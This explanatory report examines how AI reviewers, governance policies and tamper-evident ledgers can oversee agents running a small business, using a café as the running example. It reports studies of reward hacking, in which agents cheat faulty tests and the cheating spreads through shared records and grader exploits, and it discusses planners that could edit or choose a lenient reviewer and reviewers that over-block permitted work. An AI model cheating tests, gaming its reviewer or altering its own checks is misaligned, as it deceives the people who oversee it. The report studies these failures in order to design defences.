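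Four of the six concern how agents work together. One agent's error can spread to the agents that rely on it, messages can go missing or be misread, agents can be wrong about what the others know, and an agent can pursue its own target at the expense of the whole. Most of these happened in Andon Labs' shop. For example, Claudius completed a purchase before seeing Seymour's message.

Two kinds of failure bear directly on reviewers. One is what Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. The other is conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. They are easy to confuse because both end with agents agreeing on a mistake, but they need different remedies. Using a reviewer from another model family might reduce monoculture collapse, while addressing conformity bias requires reviewers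 to reach their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

Reid and colleagues offer methods for analysing these failures but don't measure how often they occur. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* says evidence for monoculture collapse has since begun to appear, and cites the 60% agreement rate that Kim and colleagues found. The best evidence on how agents influence each other comes from a November 2026 study of cheating.

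### How cheating spreads after a reviewer rejects it

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated to pass the test.

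Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Ordinary software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that work passing the visible tests is accepted.

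The label made a difference, but the cheat was harmful to show under any label. These results come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw in the record | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always marked rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94–96% |

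The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Vaid gives two explanations for the spread. The first is that an accepted cheat looks like permission, and agents often cited the acceptance when they explained their choice. The second is that even a rejected cheat showed agents a way to pass a test that every honest solution failed.

This experiment also complicates the argument against using one model for both jobs. The reviewer and the agents it influenced ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The model rejected over 99% of the cheats as a reviewer but cheated a third of the time as a worker, presumably because the reviewer had no problem of its own to solve. Sharing a model is probably more dangerous when the error comes from a false belief, which the model holds in either role, than when it comes from pressure to finish a task.

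Early warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more than rejection did. After reading a teammate's warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. In an experiment with a single unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

Handing the next problem to a new agent also seemed to reduce cheating. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

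Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used one model for most of them, and tested only programming problems with a faulty test. Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The 94% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents in a café would copy a bad purchase.

However, something similar happened in a larger team without a planted cheater. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the method spread in 27 minutes. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported it. According to Vaid, the agents that reported the cheating had no tools to stop it. An agent that notices a problem needs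 a person or a gate to report to, because telling other agents may not be enough.

In a café, the shared record would be the history of past orders. If the reviewer wrongly allows one payment without a contract, a planner that reads the history may treat it as a precedent. The loss from a missed harm then includes the later orders that copy it, which lowers the threshold for blocking. The café could also keep refused proposals in the ledger for the auditor but leave them out of the history that planners read. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats stops cheating from spreading, but nobody has yet reported the result.

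### Choosing a reviewer from another family

The measured benefit of using a different model family ranges from almost nothing to substantial. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined how 15 models from five families judged whether claims were true. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity, rather than relying only on its answers. Error correlation averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for two from the same family. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

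The reduction was small because correlation caused only about half of the shared errors. The rest were the overlap expected between any two judges that make many mistakes. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair of models and the material, so the café would learn more from testing two particular models on its own past decisions than from knowing which companies made the models.

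*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that a second model helped more when reviewers had to search for errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Using a different model probably helps more with searching than with true-or-false judgements because two reviewers can notice different problems in the same document.

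However, GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same-model reviews also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs. Song reports that some records can't be checked against the models' original output, and that software matched findings to errors without a person auditing the matches.

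The type of work mattered too. On Song's combined measure of missed errors and false alarms, the original model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code, 40.7% to 37.2%, but GPT-5.4 scored much higher on documents, 42.1% to 24.5%. This is mildly encouraging for a café, since contracts and invoices resemble documents more than code. But about 9% of outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, most often a claim that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A café's reviewer could likewise reject the purchase of a new espresso machine because it doesn't know the machine exists.

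### When a stronger relative is the better choice

A reviewer's accuracy can matter more than its independence. If two reviewers miss bad proposals at different rates, m₁ and m₂, the chance that both miss one is

m₁m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the café already has a reviewer that misses 15% of errors, and the café is choosing another. The table combines Gorbett and colleagues' average correlations with invented miss rates.

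| Additional reviewer | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 5.6% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 3.6% |
| Different family, less accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 6.7% |
| Less accurate but fully independent | 20% | 0 | 3.0% |

If the two reviewers are equally accurate, the one from a different model family is better. But the more accurate same-family reviewer does much better than the less accurate one from a different family. Only a fully independent reviewer does better, and the measurements suggest that one is hard to find among language models. Two reviewers together also can't miss more than the better one misses alone. If the more accurate same-family reviewer missed only 3%, the pair would do at least as well as with the fully independent reviewer,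 however similar the two models were.

Song's results fit this argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another company, scored between 24.0% and 27.0% on the combined measure, compared with 28.6% for the original model in a new session. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to use a weak model from another company.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions testing knowledge, a model of the same size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger one. On questions that required recalling a fact without answer options, a stronger checker was better. A same-size model from another family may therefore be enough to check an agent's choice among a few fixed payment categories, while a stronger model may be worth the money for checking its reading of an unfamiliar contract.

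### Different information and separate sources

Two excellent reviewers will make the same mistake if they read the same wrong document. *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?* (Zinner, 2026) describes an invented business whose agents connect online shops to accounting software. The agents copy a published example that records sales tax as revenue. They also write their tests from that example, so the tests expect the wrong result and every connection passes. Several customers' books are then wrong in the same way until an accountant notices. A check based on separate accounting rules could have caught the error before it reached any customer.

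*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the same argument about code. A reviewer that sees only the code can check whether it is internally consistent, but not whether it does what the owner wanted. In the café, a reviewer that sees only Mona's order for 120 eggs can confirm that the price and quantity add up. It needs a separate list of the kitchen's equipment to find out that the kitchen has nothing to cook the eggs on.

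*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three reviewers voting on an action, with two votes needed to approve it. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved 97.3% of unsafe actions. Using different models reduced this only to 96.8%, while giving the reviewers separate routes to the evidence reduced it to 6.72%. The separate routes also raised disagreement among the reviewers from 25.8% to 90.8%, which would alert a company that something was wrong.

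The researchers programmed these reviewers' errors, so the figures follow from their assumptions and don't predict how real models would behave. But the same mechanism appeared in *The Wall Street Journal*'s trial, where one set of forged board documents convinced both the shopkeeper and its manager. For the espresso machine, one reviewer could compare the invoice with the quote, and another could check the account details with the bank or through a phone number the café already had. The supplier's email and website wouldn't count as separate evidence, since a fraudster could control both.

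Another remedy is to withhold information from the reviewer, but the evidence for it is weak. Song tested reviewers with and without the original request for the work. Leaving out the request raised the combined score by 2 to 3 points for the two weaker outside models and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test whether the gains were more than chance. A reviewer of business decisions usually needs the request because it contains the authorisation. Withholding other reviewers' verdicts makes more sense, because Song found in an earlier pilot that reviewers who could see previous conclusions merely confirmed them.

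### Code checks, contradictions and human samples

Code checks complement a model well because they fail for different reasons. Tests such as Jing's have measured well how much these checks help against unsafe actions, but Jing's tests had no AI reviewer, so they don't show how often a gate would catch errors that a planner and a reviewer share. Code can also be the source of a shared error. In Vaid's experiments, the faulty test was a code check, and it accepted cheats that the whole team could then copy. A café should therefore base its gate's rules on the owner's decisions and not let the planner write them from its own assumptions.

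Gorbett and colleagues tested a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave models a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and two models that both do this share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the set of claims. The café could ask its reviewers whether an invoice matches the quote and, in a separate session, whether it differs. But if both reviewers are confident in the same wrong answer, each will answer the two questions consistently and the check will miss the error.

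A person has to look for those remaining errors, and none of these studies measured how many human review of a sample would remove. Anthropic's test of 1,053 people gives a reason for caution. Calculated from the published counts, the correlation between the people's misses and the AI reviewer's was only about 0.09, so the two were almost independent. But the people missed so many dangerous commands that this independence helped very little.

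People are more useful when they can see something the models can't, as the baristas could with the egg order. When the café's owner samples decisions, she should include some that both the planner and the reviewer approved, because disagreements already attract attention. She should check these decisions against the delivery or the bank statement instead of rereading the documents that both agents accepted.

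## Who writes the reviewer's rules and who can overrule it

An AI reviewer protects a company only if the agents it checks can't change its rules or overrule its decisions. People have to keep those powers, and the company should name those people in advance, because disputes often come up when someone is away or in a hurry.

### From the principal to the verdict

Authority should pass down in steps. The principal sets the aims and limits, and a written policy defines the blocking rights that follow from those limits for each class of decision. The reviewer applies the policy to each proposal. When the policy requires a human decision, a named person makes it.

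Official guidance also puts people in charge. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a framework for AI agents in January 2026. The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Under the current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), organisations are accountable for the agents they deploy, and leaders such as board members set the goals, permitted uses, data limits and escalation process. Data protection authorities in France, the UK and Spain have also commented on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

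IMDA recommends tying every agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Tying a purchasing agent to Mona would satisfy this, but Mona can't be held accountable, so an AI-run company has to extend the chain until it reaches a person. IMDA also advises that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a shift manager who may spend $200 can't authorise an agent to spend $2,000.

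In one of IMDA's case studies, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, authorises the payroll agent before each monthly run. The authorisation lists the staff records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The case studies describe what companies do but don't measure how well it works.

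### A sample clause

The café's policy might include this clause:

> Block a first payment to any supplier unless the file contains a signed quote and a record that a staff member confirmed the account number by phone. If both are present, escalate to the owner. While the owner is away, the bookkeeper may approve up to $2,000. If there is no answer, do not release the payment. Nobody may waive this clause for a single payment.

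Suppose the planner submits the $12,000 espresso machine payment with a signed quote but no record of a phone call. The reviewer blocks it and names the missing record. A barista phones the supplier on a number the café already trusts and records the result. The planner resubmits, and the reviewer checks that the invoice matches the quote and escalates the payment to the owner. If she is on holiday, the payment waits, because it exceeds the bookkeeper's limit. A $900 first order of cups would go to the bookkeeper instead.

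Code can enforce most of this clause by checking for a missing record, the amounts and who is on duty. The reviewer must judge whether the quote describes the right machine. IMDA likewise prefers to build human approval into the system, because a model can forget an instruction to ask for it.

### Powers to keep from the working agents

A planner that could edit the policy could remove any rule that blocked its plans. An agent can also gain this power through routine maintenance. Fainstein's *How We Built a Self-Governing AI Company (No Human Employees)* describes a small software company where five Claude agents vote on decisions. The technology agent fixes bugs in the voting code, so one of the voters maintains the system that decides whether its own proposals pass. Fainstein reports no abuse, but a faulty fix could change the outcome of every later vote.

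Working agents also shouldn't choose their reviewer. AI reviewers differ widely in how many bad requests they approve, so a planner that picked the one that let it finish the most tasks would end up with a lenient reviewer, even if its only aim was to finish its work.

A planner that controlled the reviewer's budget would have similar power. Andon Labs saved money by showing its oversight agents only short stretches of conversation, and these agents often couldn't tell whether another agent was telling the truth. A planner could also use up a fixed budget by submitting many proposals. The budget should therefore grow with the number of proposals, and any proposal the reviewer doesn't have the budget to read should wait.

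Whoever trains an AI reviewer, edits its instructions or chooses its replacement does so by some measure of success, and that measure can push the reviewer to work quickly. If the measure is decisions per hour, approving is the easiest way to do well, because a refusal requires reasons and the proposal is often resubmitted. A better measure is the total damage from missed harms and false blocks, with a separate limit on waiting time.

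### Company rules and employees' rules in Codex

Companies that use Codex can already prevent employees from controlling the reviewer that checks their agents. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes defaults, which employees can change during a session, from requirements, which they can't. An administrator can require Auto-review for everyone or let employees choose to approve actions themselves. Employees can write their own review policy, but an administrator's policy takes precedence over it. The administrator can replace only the part of the reviewer's instructions that covers the company's circumstances and risks, and OpenAI's general instructions remain.

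A company's requirements can forbid specific commands or make Codex ask before running them, but they can't permit any. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies, so employees can add restrictions but can't remove the company's. The same principle would suit a café, where a shift manager could stop the planner from ordering more milk this week but couldn't raise the planner's spending limit.

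Administrators can still leave gaps. If an employee belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the requirements of the first matching group and doesn't fill in missing settings from the other. Someone in both sales and finance could escape a finance rule if the sales group came first.

OpenAI's documentation also states that Codex continues without the company's online requirements if it can't fetch them and has no valid saved copy. A company should test what its own version does. It can also store its most important requirements on each computer, where they apply separately. A payment reviewer that can't load its policy should not allow any payments.

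### How to change the policy

Anyone, including the planner, may propose a change to the reviewer's rules. Suppose the planner proposes that the reviewer allow any order under $150 from a listed supplier. The café first replays 400 past orders under the new rule. Thirty change from blocked to allowed, and a person checks them and finds 26 good orders and 4 wasteful ones. If a false block costs $10 and a wasteful order costs $100, the change would have saved $260 and lost $400. The owner should reject or narrow it, perhaps by excluding fresh food.

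The café should also replay the cases under the old policy, because a model can judge the same case differently on different runs. If 12 verdicts change under the old policy, some of the 30 changes under the new one are probably random too.

Replay can't show how agents will behave under the new rule. For example, the planner may start placing orders for $149. Rare frauds may also be missing from the past orders, so the café should add invented ones, such as a forged letter from the owner. It could then try the rule on just paper cups and napkins for two weeks before applying it to everything. OpenAI (2026) does something similar with its own staff, keeping a common baseline while testing different settings for each team.

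OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse past review sessions before changing the policy. This can reveal patterns, but it also lets the agent under review help write the reviewer's rules, so a person should check the cases Codex relies on. OpenAI also advises changing the sandbox when too many routine actions need review, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. A café whose reviewer keeps blocking a new wholesaler should likewise update its supplier list before relaxing the policy.

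Someone outside the pipeline, such as the owner, then approves the change. The new policy gets a version number, which the ledger records with every verdict so that people can later judge a decision by the rules in force at the time. The café keeps the old version ready. Restoring it stops further mistakes but doesn't recover money. The gate should also cancel any unused approvals that depended on the withdrawn rule.

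IMDA recommends a review whenever the model, tools, business or law changes, or when performance gets worse. It suggests a lighter process for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full review for a new model. There is strong reason to review a new model, because a more capable model can block far more permitted actions than a less capable one, as Yang and colleagues found with Claude Code's reviewer.

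A small change in wording can matter too. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence increased cheating. The café should therefore replay past decisions after any change to the reviewer's instructions. The one exception is an urgent new restriction, which a person can apply at once and test afterwards.

### A human board

Paperclip makes the user the board, which has the advantage that an identifiable person makes the major decisions and can refuse a proposal. The user can also ask for a revision, which lets the chief-executive agent keep the good parts of its strategy instead of writing a new one from scratch, as it must after a rejection.

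The main weakness of requiring board approval is that work can stall while agents wait for an answer. Paperclip tells users to check their approval queue if agents don't seem to be picking up tasks. A board that answers quickly may be suffering from approval fatigue. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject proposals and how long they take to answer. A low rejection rate proves little by itself, but someone who replies to a 12-page contract after four seconds probably hasn't read it.

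### A board of agents

The five agents on Fainstein's board handle strategy, technology, finance, marketing and operations. The board votes on any proposal that costs money or affects another agent. The chief executive has a vote of 2 and can veto anything. The technology, finance and marketing agents each have a vote of 1.5 on matters in their own field. Financial proposals need more than 66% of the vote.

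The table assumes that all five agents vote on a financial proposal and that each vote outside an agent's field counts as 1, for a total of 6.5.

| Who opposes it | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finance agent alone | 77% | Passes |
| Finance agent and one other, not the chief executive | 62% | Fails |
| Two agents other than finance and the chief executive | 69% | Passes |
| Chief executive alone | 69% | Passes unless the chief executive uses its veto |

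On these assumptions, the finance agent needs an ally to vote down spending. It can also block any proposal that would leave less than seven days of runway (the balance divided by daily spending). The company started with $137 and spends very little. If it spent $1 a day, the rule would protect only the last $7.

Agents can make decisions costing less than $10 without a vote. Thirteen purchases at $9.99 would come to $129.87, nearly all of the starting money, so the exemption needs a limit on total spending. Fainstein doesn't report any such spending, and would give agents more authority over small decisions because each vote takes hours. Votes are slow because each agent runs on its own schedule, from hourly for operations to daily for finance, and learns what the others have done only when it next runs.

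Members of the board did disagree. The chief executive vetoed a marketing plan to send unsolicited emails, arguing that almost nobody would open them and they would hurt the company's reputation. But after three months the company had one product and no revenue, and Fainstein thinks a single motivated founder would have moved faster. This is one founder's account of a very small company, so it is weak evidence of how agent boards would do with more money or better tools.

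The bigger problem is that all five members are Claude. If their errors were as correlated as those of the same-family judges in *SynthAVE*, their five votes would be worth about 1.6 independent ones. A board of agents is an easy way to collect objections before a person decides, but a café shouldn't let a unanimous vote replace the owner's approval.

### A separate risk function

The Institute of Internal Auditors describes a common division of responsibility in its Three Lines Model. The first line runs the business and manages its risks. The second line advises on, monitors and challenges how the first line manages risk. The third line, internal audit, independently checks whether the other controls work. A governing body, such as a board, sits above all three and answers to the company's owners and other stakeholders.

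An AI reviewer fits best in the second line, reporting to a person responsible for risk instead of to the chief-executive agent, so that it doesn't depend on a manager with a sales target, such as Seymour. The IIA allows the second line to report directly to the board, but says it is never fully independent of management because it takes part in management's decisions. A reviewer that can block payments therefore can't also audit them.

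Internal audit has the kind of protection a reviewer needs from the planner. The board hires and dismisses the head of audit, approves the audit plan and provides the resources. In an AI-run company, the head of risk could hold the same powers over the reviewer.

The IIA published a new version of the Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the IIA kept the core structure and asked for enough separation between the first two lines for the second to notice patterns and emerging risks. In *The Three Lines in 2026*, Protecht raises the concern that the update and a companion paper let internal audit take on too much of the second line's work. A critic summarised in GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* doubts that the new version will guide many practical decisions.

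For an AI-run company, the most important omission is what happens when the second line objects. A right to challenge decisions doesn't include a right to block them, so the company has to give the reviewer that right in its own policy.

A separate risk function costs money, and it may become too cautious, since people blame a risk manager for a fraud but rarely for a lost sale. The owner should therefore decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error. A café can't employ a risk department, but its bookkeeper could supervise the reviewer for a few hours a month. The owner would approve strategy and other large commitments, as in Paperclip, and the bookkeeper would handle smaller escalations. Nobody has compared the three arrangements in similar businesses, so this recommendation is based on their weaknesses, not measured results.

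### Disputes, absences and a failed reviewer

If the reviewer and the chief-executive agent disagree, the block should stand until a person decides. The chief-executive agent can revise the proposal, drop it or escalate it with both sides' reasons. If the owner keeps overruling the reviewer on the same kind of purchase, she should change the policy so that the dispute doesn't recur.

A block can itself cause harm. If the café's refrigerator fails on a Saturday, delaying a $600 repair could ruin $2,000 of food. The policy should list such emergencies in advance, with a spending limit and approved repair firms. One of Andon Labs' agents declared a "nuclear" payment crisis over a slow reply, so the chief-executive agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency itself.

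The principal may also order something that the policy forbids. Suppose the owner texts the planner to pay a new supplier immediately, without the required phone call. The reviewer should refuse, because the text may be forged, and even if it is real, a hurried owner is an easy target for fraud. She can still change the clause through the normal process or make the payment herself from her own bank login. She shouldn't be able to lift a rule that protects staff or customers, or one that the law requires, just because she owns the business. If there are several owners, the policy should state how many must agree to a change.

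The policy should name a deputy for absences, the dates covered and a lower spending limit. The deputy can't approve a purchase they proposed, and no agent should serve as a deputy. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if nobody is available to approve it, or if it is a new kind of action that no approval policy covers.

If a reviewer stops answering, the gate can keep passing payments the owner has already approved, such as the rent, and send everything else to a person. A reviewer that approves almost everything is more dangerous because work appears to continue normally. The person responsible for risk should be able to immediately withdraw the reviewer's power to allow actions and return to an earlier version of it. The café could keep a second model as a backup, but only if it has already tested that model on past decisions.

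### Suspending the whole company

The owner, the bookkeeper and, in a larger company, the head of risk should each be able to suspend all the agents without a second signature. A needless suspension might mean a day of late orders for the café, but waiting for someone else to sign could let a faulty agent empty the account. Restarting the agents should take two people and an explanation of what went wrong. Code can automatically pause a single agent that passes a limit. An agent should be able to raise an alarm but not suspend all the agents, because anyone who deceived it could then shut down the business.

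Paperclip has a button that pauses one agent or the whole company. During an incident, pausing an agent is better than deleting it, because the owner may need its records. But a pause may not stop subscriptions or transfers that the bank has already scheduled, so the owner should also freeze the agents' payment cards and withdraw their passwords.

| Activity | During a suspension |
|---|---|
| New orders, contracts and price changes | Stop |
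| Payments already sent to the bank | A person checks what happened before anyone tries again |
| Wages, rent and taxes | The owner or bookkeeper pays them by hand |
| Coffee sales | Baristas continue at the last approved prices |
| Refrigeration and security alarms | Continue, with alerts going to a person |
| Customer complaints and contract deadlines | A person takes over the list |
| The ledger | Continues, including a record of what people do by hand |

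People can take over only if they still know how to do the work. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over more tasks, leaving them unable to carry out critical processes when the agents fail. The café could suspend its agents' accounts for one quiet day every few months and have staff order milk, pay an invoice and answer customers themselves. This would show what the café needs to fix before a real suspension, such as staff being unable to log in to the wholesaler's website.

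## How decisions are recorded and the reviewer is audited

The ledger lets someone who wasn't present work out what the agents did and why. An auditor uses it to test whether the reviewer and the other controls worked, including on decisions that nobody questioned at the time. Because entries can go missing, the auditor also has to compare the ledger with records that the agents don't control, such as bank statements.

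### What a ledger entry contains

An entry should contain enough for a later reader to repeat the decision. COSO, a US committee of accounting and audit bodies, publishes a framework that many companies use to design their internal controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends keeping prompts, system messages, outputs, sources, the model version and its settings, in proportion to what is at stake. An entry for a payment should also include the approval and the bank's reply.

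This invented entry records the café's $12,000 payment for the espresso machine.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | No. 4812. Resubmits no. 4790, which the reviewer blocked for lack of a phone record |
| Proposed by | Planner (model and version), acting on the owner's message of 2 March |
| Exact action | Transfer $12,000 to Northside Espresso, full account number, invoice 2207 |
| Evidence shown | Invoice, signed quote and the barista's record of the phone call, each with its digest |
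| Rules in force | Policy version 14, gate rules version 9 |
| First gate check | Referred to a person because the supplier is new; $12,000 held |
| Reviewer | Model and version, instructions version 6 |
| Verdict and reason | Escalate. The invoice matches the quote, but a first payment of this size needs the owner |
| Approval | Owner, 4 March, 9:12, for this payment only |
| Override | None |
| Execution | Second gate check passed at 9:13; bank accepted the transfer at 9:14, with reference number |
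| Settlement | Bank confirmed on 5 March |
| Chain | Digest of the previous entry |

The ledger is append-only, so nobody can fill in a blank field later. Each step adds a line with the decision number, and software assembles the lines into a table like this one. To correct a mistake, someone adds a new line that refers to the old one.

The evidence field should hold what the reviewer received. If the software shortened the invoice, the café needs the shortened copy as well as the original. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewer overlooked the unwanted grinder or never saw that page. A digest can confirm that a document hasn't changed, but it can't restore a lost one, so the café has to keep the files too. The reviewer's reason is only text that a model produced, so an auditor should check it against the evidence.

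### Hash chaining in plain steps

Hash chaining makes later changes to the ledger detectable. It uses the same kind of digest that ties an approval to exact content.

1. The software computes a digest of entry 1.
2. It writes that digest into entry 2, then computes a digest of the whole of entry 2.
3. It writes the second digest into entry 3, and so on.
4. An auditor recomputes every digest and compares it with the copy in the next entry.

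If someone changes entry 1 from $12,000 to $2,000, its digest no longer matches the copy in entry 2. Correcting that copy changes entry 2's digest, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 3. Someone who controls the whole ledger could recompute every later digest, so the café should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as its accountant. A forger would then have to change the accountant's copy as well.

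The outside copy also protects the end of the chain. Tallam deleted one record at random from a chained log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone detected 88.2% of the deletions, and regularly recording the latest digest outside the log detected all of them. The chain missed only deletions of the last record, because no later record refers to it. The 11.8% miss rate implies that the test logs had about eight or nine records each. In a ledger of 50,000 entries, a random deletion would almost never hit the last one, but a thief hiding a payment made a minute ago would choose that entry. If the café sends its digest every evening, the latest entries remain unprotected until then.

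A sound chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that every event got an entry. If an agent pays a supplier and the entry for that payment never reaches the ledger, the entries before and after still link perfectly.

### Entries that never reach the ledger

Jing measured how many entries a ledger loses when several processes write to it at once. The ledger lost 9.66% of entries with two writers, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. Another 12 lines were torn, leaving their text incomplete or garbled. The software that read the ledger skipped malformed lines without a warning, so the record could look complete to anyone who opened it. When only one process wrote to the ledger, every decision had all its records.

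With the repair, only one process can write at a time, and it writes each entry in a single operation and forces it onto the disk before continuing. Jing then found no lost entries in five runs at each number of writers tested, up to eight. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which hardly matters for a payment that already waits for a model and a person. A café needs the repair even if its agents rarely write at the same moment, because its gate, reviewer, executor and approval screen all write to the ledger. Hash chaining needs it too, because two processes could otherwise link their entries to the same previous entry.

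A long ledger can also slow the controls, because the executor searches it to check whether an approval is still unused. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent entry took 164 milliseconds. Jing then made the software read the ledger from the end, which cut the time to 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines in a month or two.

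The café should number each proposal when the planner creates it, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers. It should also count malformed lines every day. The executor shouldn't pay if it can't write to the ledger.

### Evidence records and audit agents

Tallam's five-plane architecture has one component that makes each decision and four that enforce it, covering networks, identities, devices and data. Each decision produces one digitally signed evidence record, which contains the decision, the policy clauses behind it, a report from each enforcing component, links to related records and the full chain of delegation. The chain is needed because if the owner instructs Mona and Mona instructs a purchasing agent, a record that names only the purchasing agent can't show whose authority the agent used.

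Tallam also wants auditors to be able to draw conclusions from incomplete records. Each record must therefore make sense on its own and identify the adjacent records, so that an auditor can distinguish a missing record from an action that never happened. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, reconstructions from partial records never ruled out an action that had taken place. This is a weak test, because a reconstruction that allowed for every possible action would also pass. The agents and enforcement components were simulated, so the test checks the logic of the design but not how it would work in a business.

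In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) proposes checking the log while the agent works. Each tool call produces a signed, timestamped receipt containing digests of the input and output. Small "audit agents" compare the receipts with a written statement of what the agent may do. They use fixed rules, a statistical classifier and a comparison of the agent's explanations with its goals. If the combined score from these checks falls too low, the system can ask the agent to justify itself, block its tools or pause it. The audit agents are closer to reviewers than to auditors because they work inside the pipeline and can stop it.

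Gupta tested the design in 150 episodes, using agents that were built on small models and could search, run code and edit files. In the results table, the design detected violations in 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 seconds for simpler log monitoring. That is a 45% reduction, but the text gives it as 12.4%. The false alarm rate is under 7% in the text but 9% in the table, and the time to fix a problem is about six seconds in the text but 9.2 seconds in the table. These disagreements make it hard to rely on any of the figures, and Gupta gives no rate for violations that the audit agents missed. Even if the 11.9-second average is right, it is too slow for a bank transfer, which needs a check before it goes out.

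In Gupta's results, signed receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in 85% of episodes but left some part of the sequence unclear in the other 15%.

### Guidance from the audit profession

The professional guidance published in 2026 adds to earlier publications on AI, and most of it covers AI in general rather than AI reviewers. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026), COSO released its guidance on 23 February. The guidance covers agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and it treats prompts and thresholds as controlled settings, with a change history and a way to restore old versions. The Institute of Internal Auditors has since added practical tools for its own AI framework, as IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced in August.

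The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), followed on 30 March with its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first guidance of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance covers the AI tools that auditors use, not the agents that run their clients. Its tests suit both, because in each case someone has to find out whether a model's output is good enough to rely on.

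US regulators have been slower. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies, has updated its standards on technology-assisted analysis, but CalCPA, a Californian accountants' society, notes that the changes don't specifically cover AI. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), board member Christina Ho said audit firms need clear guidance on validating models and documenting their use. In July 2026, the PCAOB named a 12-member council to advise on inspections and new technology, according to the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026).

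None of this sets a maximum miss rate for the café's reviewer. The FRC leaves the tolerance for errors to professional judgement, and COSO expects companies to set their own thresholds. So the owner has to choose a maximum based on the losses at stake, and the auditor has to design a test large enough to check it.

### An audit in six steps

The audit starts with the design. The auditor lists every way that money, data or a promise can leave the business and checks that each one goes through the gate, and through the reviewer where the policy requires it. The auditor also checks who can change the reviewer's settings. COSO recommends that whoever configures an AI system not also approve its outputs. Reading the design isn't enough, since none of the four faults in Jing's system was found that way.

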